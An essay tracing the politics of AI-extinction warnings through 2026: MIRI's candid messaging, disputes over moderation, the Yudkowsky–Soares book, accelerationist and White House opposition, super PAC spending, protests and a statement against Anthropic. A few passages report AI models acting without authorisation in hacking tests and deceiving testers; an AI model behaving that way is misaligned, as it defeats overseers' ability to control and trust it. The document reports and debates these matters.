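MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 aimed to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its first audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience, and then the public, whose demands make regulation more likely. MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She declined because she saw "a void at the candid end of the communication spectrum". Many organisations were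 already taking the diplomatic approach, she wrote, and their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public.

Under this strategy, MIRI would not organise protests, and it hoped to find a main spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. While arguing for a shutdown, it would also ask for an "off-switch", meaning agreements and controls that would let governments stop AI development later. It expected people new to the subject to hear of the danger on a talk show or social media and then look for a book or website. This resembles Yudkowsky's three steps of 1999, except that people now hear the worst part first.

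In June 2025, Soares added to the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay written to encourage other advocates (Soares, 2025). Together, the two documents make a case that starts from the policy of a worldwide halt, which would cost companies and governments enormous sums and require rival powers to inspect each other. Nobody would accept that to prevent biased hiring software or rude chatbots, so MIRI thinks lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, "including their children". This seems right if the goal is a halt. It doesn't give a group that wants only safety tests and incident reports a reason to be blunt, because smaller dangers would justify those measures.

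A mild demand can also make a grave warning look insincere. Soares's example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends drafting it to be explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of those friends concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He thought the warning about extinction had not reached them, and that anyone who expected everybody to die would ask for more than a yearly report. He admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the bill's failure did not show which of them was right.

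Softening a warning can also damage the speaker's credibility later. Suppose an adviser spends a year warning a senator about terrorists who use AI to make germs, and then says that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. The senator will wonder why she didn't hear this before and what else the adviser is withholding. Soares described a dinner in late 2024 at which the boldest warning the other guests could give an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he already had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years. But this is only one official, whom Soares could not name, and Soares chose the story because it supported his view.

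Finally, Soares argued that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. He wanted speakers to be frank about the content of their beliefs without being rude, and he thought one could politely tell a senator that the senator need not agree. He contrasted people who fear superintelligence but talk only about bioweapons with someone who says, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but he warned them against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and no longer feel free to ask for the reasons. Soares accepted that a speaker should take account of what the listener believes.

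His best evidence was the response to advance copies of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the famous people they did not know never answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. The replies show that blunt language does not always put off serious people, but that politicians still saw a downside to being associated with it.

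### Whether moderation is a form of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher case in late 2023. They had met many people who thought progress towards AGI should stop but campaigned for something milder, and kept quiet about what they really wanted, because they considered a stop infeasible. Leahy and Alfour wrote that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying", whatever your intentions.

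They also argued that this silence hurt everyone who spoke up. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add safeguards or pause if its AI develops certain dangerous abilities. Because many safety researchers publicly supported these policies, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that most of the safety community opposed a halt, and Amodei could describe a moratorium as the far end of an extreme position. If everyone who privately wanted a halt said so on the same day, the position would no longer look extreme.

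Some readers of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as he does not conceal that he would prefer $20. Paul Christiano, whom the essay accused of "the loudest silence", replied in the discussion that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. Another participant thought that well-enforced scaling policies could bring the risk below 5 per cent, and someone who believes that can support the policies honestly.

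One participant raised a harder case. He had talked to people working on AI policy in Washington, many of whom promoted rules against AI-designed germs. They did fear such germs, but they feared an AI takeover more. He considered this lying only if they played down the takeover risk when asked about it directly. A second participant cited a Senate hearing at which the chairman asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny began "I don't know" and went on to recommend standards and outside audits. The second participant thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. A third replied that calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch, which is fair because nobody knows how large the risk is.

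Alfour later explained in *On Lies and Liars* that by a lie he meant any communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, including omissions and even accidents. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who is looking for your friend. A definition this wide makes "liar" a poor accusation, because it covers people who have done nothing wrong. But his complaint doesn't depend on the word. It is close to Yudkowsky's old rule that the essentials should not change when the listener learns the rest. An adviser can answer the complaint and follow the rule by adding, "I would prefer a worldwide halt, but this bill would help."

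Advisers have a practical reason for not stating the risk of extinction plainly. One participant who had talked to people in Washington described what they call "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic newcomers meet with congressional staff, get basic facts wrong and propose a licensing scheme. The staff are polite, then laugh about the meeting over drinks. When a respected think tank brings nearly the same proposal six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools. The participant believed this effect was real, but he also suspected that fear of it made everyone repeat the same mild points, so officials never discovered how many serious people held the stronger view.

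People inside the companies show the same caution. In the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one researcher who supported a global moratorium wrote that people at AI labs tend to be "cagier and less blunt about these things than is ideal".

### A bestseller with its conclusion on the cover

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. It argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book leaves the finer points to a long online supplement, which also includes a draft treaty.

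*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reports that it placed seventh on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book non-fiction and eighth in hardcover. The publisher's description cites best-of-the-year lists in The New Yorker and The Guardian. MIRI (2025) reports that interviews with the authors drew millions of views, and that endorsements came from people as different as the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. The attention also did not quickly bring in the donations MIRI sought, as its fundraiser that winter collected just over $1.8 million towards a target of $6 million.

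MIRI reported that journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times, opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5 per cent chance of killing him, and compares him to a doomsday preacher. MIRI had wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky as its public face, but newspapers are more likely to write about a person who makes a startling prediction than an institute that has drafted a treaty.

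The most substantial criticism concerned evidence. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, observed that Yudkowsky had formed his conclusions when he expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and had not changed them now that companies train AI on vast amounts of human writing. She thought this training might give AI some human values. A MIRI employee replied that how AI is built had never been central to the argument, and that growing a system nobody understands makes the problem worse. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on automating jobs with AI, treated the book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, but found parables and analogies where they wanted evidence. A short popular book can hardly avoid some of this, but MIRI most hopes to convince people who will read only the book.

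According to MIRI (2026), several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI also reports that in early 2026 the book's authors helped brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting, and Representative Brad Sherman cited the book when he announced a bill on keeping AI controllable. Kestin and Soares found at Harvard that hearing the argument in person can also shift an audience's views.

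In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many similar ones had not. Timing was probably a large part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation during tests of their hacking ability. That autumn, MIRI wrote about calls from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

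It is hard to say how much plain speaking contributed to this change. Shlegeris argued in 2025 that official opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke frankly had spent years presenting arguments and demonstrations to politicians. Both causes could have contributed, since an alarming incident gives people a reason to listen, but someone still has to have explained what it might mean. However, advocates had been explaining the risk for more than twenty years, and most of the attention came after AI improved.

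### Certainty, compromise and failed forecasts

When MIRI published its 2024 strategy, readers on LessWrong criticised it at length. One agreed that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but saw no good argument that doom was more than 80 per cent likely without a global pause. Another feared that near-certainty was the least believable part of MIRI's case and that stressing it would discredit the rest. He would rather tell people that experts disagree completely, so nobody can claim to know that building superintelligence is safe. Listeners would have to accept much less to agree with this argument, and he thought it would be enough to turn most of them against the race to build it.

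A MIRI supporter replied that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to say "we're really not sure", and that MIRI does not claim to speak for all experts. This is a good defence of stating a high estimate, but it doesn't justify leaving out the disagreement. Yudkowsky can tell an audience that he expects everyone to die, that many experts put the risk far lower, and that even their figures would be intolerable for a bridge or an aircraft.

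Other readers objected to the word "everyone". They argued that an AI that took control might keep some people alive, because if it cared about humans even slightly, it could spare them while giving up almost nothing. One critic thought it less than 50 per cent likely that a takeover would kill literally all humans, and warned that allies who could not defend the literal claim would have to distance themselves from MIRI. He suggested saying that AI might violently take over the world. MIRI's communications manager answered that this sounded like *Terminator*, where humans band together to defeat the robots, and she wanted to convey a total loss of control. A colleague added that MIRI's staff would not be comfortable saying "everyone" if they thought survivors were likely. The difference between killing everyone and killing nearly everyone hardly matters to a voter deciding whether to allow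 such an AI, but specialists check whether a sentence is true as written, and can reject a warning over its wording when they would have accepted its substance.

Blunt warnings may also prevent a compromise. Shlegeris thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, and did not see which opponents would have changed sides. Soares recalled accepting at the time that a bill focused on extinction might do worse in the legislature, but he expected it to improve the public discussion. Their disagreement depends on how valuable a modest law would be.

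Suppose a modest law would lower the risk of extinction by two percentage points and has a 30 per cent chance of passing. Campaigning for it alone lowers the risk by 0.6 points on average. A worldwide halt would lower the risk by 40 points, but openly demanding one reduces the modest law's chance to 10 per cent. If the demand gives the halt a 3 per cent chance, it lowers the risk by an average of 1.4 points, counting both measures, which is more than twice as much as campaigning for the law alone. If the halt's chance is only 0.5 per cent, demanding it lowers the risk by 0.4 points, which is less than campaigning for the law alone.

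Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much half-measures would help. MIRI thinks they would help very little, and its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes a halt as the only scenario in its study of possible policies without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is closer to 25 per cent has more to lose from a badly designed halt. One commenter on Soares's essay said that advocates who simply demand a halt resemble the Iranian leftists who agreed that the Shah had to go but did not control what replaced him.

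Forecasts can also damage the cause by being wrong. Yudkowsky's early predicted dates passed, and he was dismissive of the neural networks that now dominate the field. The book's title contains no date, so no year can prove it wrong. Critics answered that this makes the theory impossible to test until it is too late, and asked what evidence could then have made MIRI more confident. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a beginner will lose to a strong chess program, though nobody can predict the moves.

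The chess example is true but weaker than it looks, because it compares programs everyone has seen win with a superintelligence nobody has seen. If a speaker names a year for the end of the world and that year passes, opponents can quote the failed prediction. It is better to make predictions that can be checked sooner, such as that AI systems will deceive their testers, and to admit when they turn out wrong. MIRI's employees say that deception and hacking by recent models match what they had long expected. That would be stronger evidence if they had published the predictions beforehand, with dates and probabilities.

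### Radical demands and radical tactics

MIRI's description of a lack of candid voices suggests a division of labour, in which blunt groups state the whole case and moderate ones negotiate. Advocates sometimes defend this by citing the radical flank effect, the effect a movement's most extreme wing has on support for its moderate wing. It can be positive, if extremists make moderates look reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what its extremists do. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had risen during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. Much else was happening in those years, so the donations alone can't show what caused the rise.

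Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, the psychologists who studied dire climate messages, have tested both sides of the effect. In 2020, they and Chloe Kovacheff reported that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that staged them. In 2022, Feinberg, Willer and Brent Simpson published two experiments in which 2,772 people read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. People supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, because the moderate group looked milder by comparison, but not when the radical group only had extreme aims.

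MIRI has an extreme aim but uses ordinary tactics, such as writing books, giving interviews and briefing politicians. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that its bluntness makes a moderate think tank more popular, though they do not show that it does any harm either. Smashing data centres to gain that benefit would be wrong and would probably turn people against the advocates' cause. The *Time* essay may be an exception. Yudkowsky used an ordinary tactic, a magazine article, but readers who took its mention of airstrikes as a call to violence may have reacted as they would to an extreme tactic.

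The participants in these experiments were also members of the public saying whom they supported, and bargaining among politicians may work differently. A British minister who rejects a bill to criminalise superintelligence might offer compulsory testing that he would not have offered if nobody had asked for more. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in AI policy.

A simpler and better reason to divide the work between blunt and moderate groups is that advocates disagree about the risk, and officials need to hear from people who hold each view. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent and wants compulsory testing is more convincing on testing than MIRI, which thinks testing will not save anyone. Blunt warnings can also win mainstream support, as ControlAI showed by collecting signatures from British politicians. The arrangement fails if moderate groups try to gain respectability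 by dismissing a halt to AI development as absurd when their own staff want one, or if blunt groups call every moderate a liar, including the sincere ones.

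## Who has organised against the warnings since 2023

Organised resistance from people who build AI took longer to arrive than the other reactions early advocates feared. In 2010 it consisted of an essay by Ben Goertzel. By 2026 investors and company founders were funding a network of political committees, and White House officials had called anyone who asked for strict rules a "doomer", an insult for people who predict catastrophe. Much of the public had also become hostile, but to AI and the companies building it, mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

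### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He asked what evidence could prove the fear of extinction wrong, and wrote that believers had no good answer.

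Andreessen then compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition in the United States, who included both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who got rich from the ban. In his view, AI's bootleggers were company heads who wanted licensing rules that would keep out new competitors. He likened the sincere believers to a cult and wrote that their position was "already calling for physical violence", a charge that Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes had made easy to make.

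Andreessen's toaster argument is weak, because a chess program isn't alive either and still beats people who are trying to win. The advocates fear a machine that pursues the wrong goal very competently, and it wouldn't need feelings to do that. His argument about motives is better, since some company heads would gain from licensing. But his firm invests in AI start-ups that licensing would hurt, so a reader who distrusts one side because of its financial interests should distrust the other too.

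In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". Goertzel had made a milder version of this argument in 2010. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 150 million deaths. That is slightly less than 2 per cent of the 8 billion people alive, so on these figures the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks it would lower the risk by far more than that, and Andreessen thinks there is almost no risk to lower, a disagreement that calling the other side murderers does not settle.

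Andreessen's manifesto also honoured "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous Twitter user who had helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, and its followers call people who want to slow AI down "decels". Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon held that life and intelligence naturally spread by capturing more and more energy, and that people should help this happen. But a superintelligence that killed everyone might also capture energy very well, so the process isn't necessarily good for people.

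The accelerationists' political argument is stronger. They fear that whoever has the power to shut down everyone else's AI will use that power to rule them, so they would rather spread the technology widely. Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist are based on a similar fear. The advocates reply that spreading a technology nobody can control makes the danger worse. They may be right, but their reply does not address who would have the power to shut AI down.

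### "Doomer" as a charge in Washington

The second Trump administration adopted much of this argument. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That August David Sacks, a venture investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He pointed out that several companies' models had stayed close in ability, whereas the doomers had predicted that one would improve itself and leave the rest behind.

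This was a fair criticism of anyone who had expected a single project to take a clear lead by then. But five evenly matched companies can all build such a machine, so the criticism is not much comfort to someone who thinks nobody could control one.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about his fear of what the industry was making. Sacks responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, so a government official was now making Andreessen's bootlegger argument.

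The word "doomer" is useful to officials because it covers both people who want AI companies to publish safety plans and people who want a worldwide halt. The two groups have little in common on policy, but an official who calls them all doomers can answer the modest proposal by ridiculing the drastic one. Congress was less hostile than the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the administration supported the ban.

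The government's harshest treatment of a company that warns about AI seems to have had causes unrelated to predictions of extinction. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) attributes this to the company's refusal to let its AI decide to kill without human oversight. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline, which Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) attributes to an old grudge of Trump's. Techdirt is a sharp critic of the administration and may be wrong about the grudge.

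Companies have also pressured small advocacy groups. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics, and both groups denied that he was behind their work. A subpoena costs a large company little, but a group with a few employees may have to stop campaigning while it finds a lawyer.

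### Political committees and the 2026 elections

In August 2025 the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The founders copied the structure of Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024, and shared a strategist with it, as Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* explains. One committee supports Democrats and another Republicans, so the network can reward friends and punish opponents in both parties.

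Its organisers say they want a single national set of rules. Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that the group supports "pro-innovation candidates" who see the need for a national framework. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, instead describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that operates in 50 states has a legitimate reason to want one law and would also benefit if that law were weak.

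By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counts $80.8 million given to the committees that must report their income. The rest may include pledges and donations to an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

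Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company itself has given millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured lighter regulation $22 million, as Fortune (2026) reported from figures compiled by Transformer. The advocates' side is therefore well funded, partly by the AI industry itself. Anthropic's gifts also give Sacks's accusation some support, since a company that gives millions to supporters of regulation presumably expects the regulation to do it little harm.

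The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, lists the most competitive contests. The main ones were these:

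| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
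| Nebraska, Senate | | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future's victory over Bores therefore did not defeat the policy he had campaigned on. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise found that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the June primaries.

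The network then became cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributed this to public anger over data centres and jobs. The money may have hurt the candidate it was meant to help in South Carolina, where her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

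Democrats won control of Congress in November, and most Republicans backed by either network lost, including Public First's candidate in Florida. Because the whole party did badly, these losses are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Wins can also mislead. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and then advertised the combined rate of about 92 per cent.

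The effect most likely to last is on other state lawmakers, and a count of election winners would not show it. A lawmaker considering an AI safety bill now knows that it may bring an $8 million campaign against her. She may work on housing instead, and nobody will record that the money influenced her. She may equally notice that supporters spent $15 million on Bores's behalf and conclude that working on AI safety is good for a career.

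### Researchers who object to the subject

The AI-ethics researchers who oppose talk of extinction have little else in common with Andreessen. They study biased software, the surveillance of workers and the use of people's writing and pictures without permission, and most want more regulation of AI companies.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the open letter calling for a six-month pause within days of its publication in March 2023. All four had worked on a well-known 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the people and companies already doing harm. They agreed that regulation was needed, and wanted it to make companies disclose what data they train on and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

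These critics also suspect that frightening predictions advertise the product. They add that the predictions lead reporters to write about future machines instead of the underpaid workers who label training data. Sam Altman's record lends some support to the suspicion about advertising. In May 2023 he told the Senate that AI could do great harm and suggested licensing the most capable systems. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed modest duties on the company. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

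In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the criticism to the movement's history. They grouped the Extropians, transhumanists, rationalists, effective altruists and related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argued that their members share a wish to remake humanity that goes back to eugenics. In their view, the people racing to build a godlike machine and the people warning about it come from one tradition and reinforce each other's importance. The history is partly right, since Yudkowsky both tried to build such a machine and warned about it within a few years. But it can't show whether the machine would be dangerous, for the same reason that the comparison with religion can't.

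The advocates answered that the two concerns do not compete. When the one-sentence statement came out, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argued that societies can deal with several risks at once. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments later supported this for individual readers. Another reply is that the industry has spent tens of millions of dollars to avoid rules proposed partly because of these warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were its advertising. The ethics researchers could answer that a company can enjoy a reputation for power and still fight the rules, as Altman's record suggests. But that criticism applies to the company heads, not to an institute such as MIRI, which has no product and wants the companies' products banned.

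### What the public turned against

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It reached 52 per cent in August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in June 2025. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

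The jump came during the eight months when ChatGPT spread and the warnings of extinction made headlines, so nobody can separate their effects. The figure barely changed over the next two years as the warnings continued. A September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 63 per cent of respondents wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligent AI. An organiser of the protest group Stop AI cited this poll but conceded that answering a question framed in a particular way does not commit people to much, and that most Americans probably did not yet feel strongly about the issue.

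By 2026 many voters felt strongly about data centres. On 3 November they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits the same anger with helping Democrats win.

A town's vote to reject a data centre over its water supply is not a vote on superintelligence. The company can build in another county, and many of the voters would presumably accept a data centre that used less water and whose owner paid for its power lines. Such votes do make computing power slower and more expensive to install, which people who want more time will welcome. But advocates who claimed the result as support for a worldwide halt would be doing what Fairshake did with its 92 per cent figure.

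The warnings may still have contributed to the mood. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centre construction, along with AI systems said to "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". He listed extinction last, and as a reason people dislike the industry, not the people worried about extinction. Early advocates had expected nearly the opposite, that a frightened public would turn on them. Polls on AI rarely ask what people think of those who warn about it, so some irritation could have gone unmeasured, but voters have not organised against the advocates the way they have against data centres.

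### Miller's case for moral stigma

In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a public revolt against AI. In a May 2023 essay, Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, described how such a revolt might succeed. He argued that forecasts of when AI would match human intelligence focused too much on technical difficulty and too little on whether people would let the work continue. He took no position in the essay on whether a revolt would be good, but he has argued elsewhere that people should treat building such AI as shameful.

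Miller based his argument on stigma, the tendency to regard harmful things as evil and to shun anyone involved with them. He expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI that disgust people, and violence by criminals or terrorists using AI to trigger this reaction. He thought decades of films had already prepared the public to be frightened. Once building AI became disgraceful, he predicted, researchers would leave for other well-paid work, because they are used to admiration and have no experience of being hated. Investors would sell, and then landlords, banks and chip suppliers would refuse to deal with the companies for fear of sharing the disgrace.

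Miller expected laws to follow stigma. He pointed out that governments banned chemical weapons after the public had seen what gas did in the First World War, and that many countries restricted human cloning once people found it repugnant. He thought stigma in both the United States and China would make a treaty possible, and that no treaty would be possible without it. He opposed violence, which he expected would make the campaigners lose their moral advantage.

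One objection to this plan is that the people most sensitive to shame are probably also the most careful. If 300 of 1,000 researchers worry about safety, and stigma drives out half of them and a tenth of the others, 780 remain, of whom 150 worry. The work slows, but the share of researchers who worry about safety falls from 30 per cent to 19.

Stigma is also hard to confine to the most dangerous work. Public fear of nuclear energy helped to stop the construction of power stations in the United States, while the government went on making warheads. Anger at AI could likewise end a hospital's use of diagnostic software without stopping a secret military project. Miller describes a stigma so strong that landlords would turn AI researchers away and therapists would refuse to treat them. This is unpleasant in itself, and it would punish people who test AI for dangerous behaviour along with those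 trying to build the most powerful system first.

Events since 2023 have gone partly his way. Jobs did become a cause of anger, and politicians found that AI money could embarrass them. But the chokepoints have not closed, and shame evidently did not deter investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

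### Blockades, a threat and a firebomb

Most campaigners against AI have relied on talks, leaflets and lawful demonstrations, but Stop AI went further by blocking doors. It announced that its members would sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office on 21 October 2024 and return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody. They planned to argue in court that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm, a defence that climate protesters have used with mixed results. Police arrested members at this and later blockades.

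The group insisted that it was non-violent, and one organiser said he would not work with anyone who planned violence. In its press release, the group put the chance that AI as capable as people would cause extinction at more than 99 per cent. It also gave a range of expert estimates, which the organiser admitted a colleague had produced by combining two surveys that could not sensibly be combined. A reader told him that only a small minority of even those worried about AI would accept the 99 per cent figure, and that the group would sound like cranks who are easy to dismiss.

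In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man who had helped found Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member, renounced non-violence and made statements that led the member to fear he would get a weapon. It said it had expelled him, told the police and warned the companies. No attack took place that day.

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man from Texas, and in June they were investigating whether he had had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing in July, details of his mental health emerged and the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). No court had yet tested the evidence about who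 threw it or why, and the choice of target alone is not enough reason to blame the warnings for the attack.

In August the police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the occupation a protest against AI. It was a sit-in rather than an attack, and people can have many reasons for occupying an AI company's office.

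Even so, advocates have some responsibility for preventing violence. A person who believes that a few hundred named people are about to kill everyone might conclude that killing them first is self-defence. The usual answer is that this would not work, because other people would take over the research and the public would side with the victims. The experiments on extreme protest support the claim about public sympathy. The answer is correct but not reassuring on its own, and advocates do better to add that murder is wrong. They can also avoid calling researchers murderers, a word Andreessen should have avoided for the same reason.

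Opponents were accusing advocates of violence well before any of these events. Andreessen did so in June 2023, in about 1,000 words on the motives of people worried about AI. At that time, the only violence in question was an airstrike that a treaty might authorise. An actual attack makes the accusation much more persuasive, whatever the attacker's reasons turn out to be.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

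On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, people from nearly every side of these disputes signed a three-sentence statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that AI which improves itself could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety promises, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

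Verdon and Nate Soares of MIRI both signed. Connor Leahy, who had debated Verdon at length in early 2024, signed as a director of ControlAI. Torres, who regards Soares's movement as a descendant of eugenics, also signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, Miller, the AI-ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury and Bill McKibben, who had argued for bans at the Singularity Summit in 2006. Hendrycks, whose organisation led the effort, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The effort gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

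The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers opposite complaints about Anthropic, so each signer can read it in his own way. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Sacks and many accelerationists accuse it of frightening states into passing too many. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said that it had "joined" the coalition, which sounds more like a spontaneous gathering than something it led.

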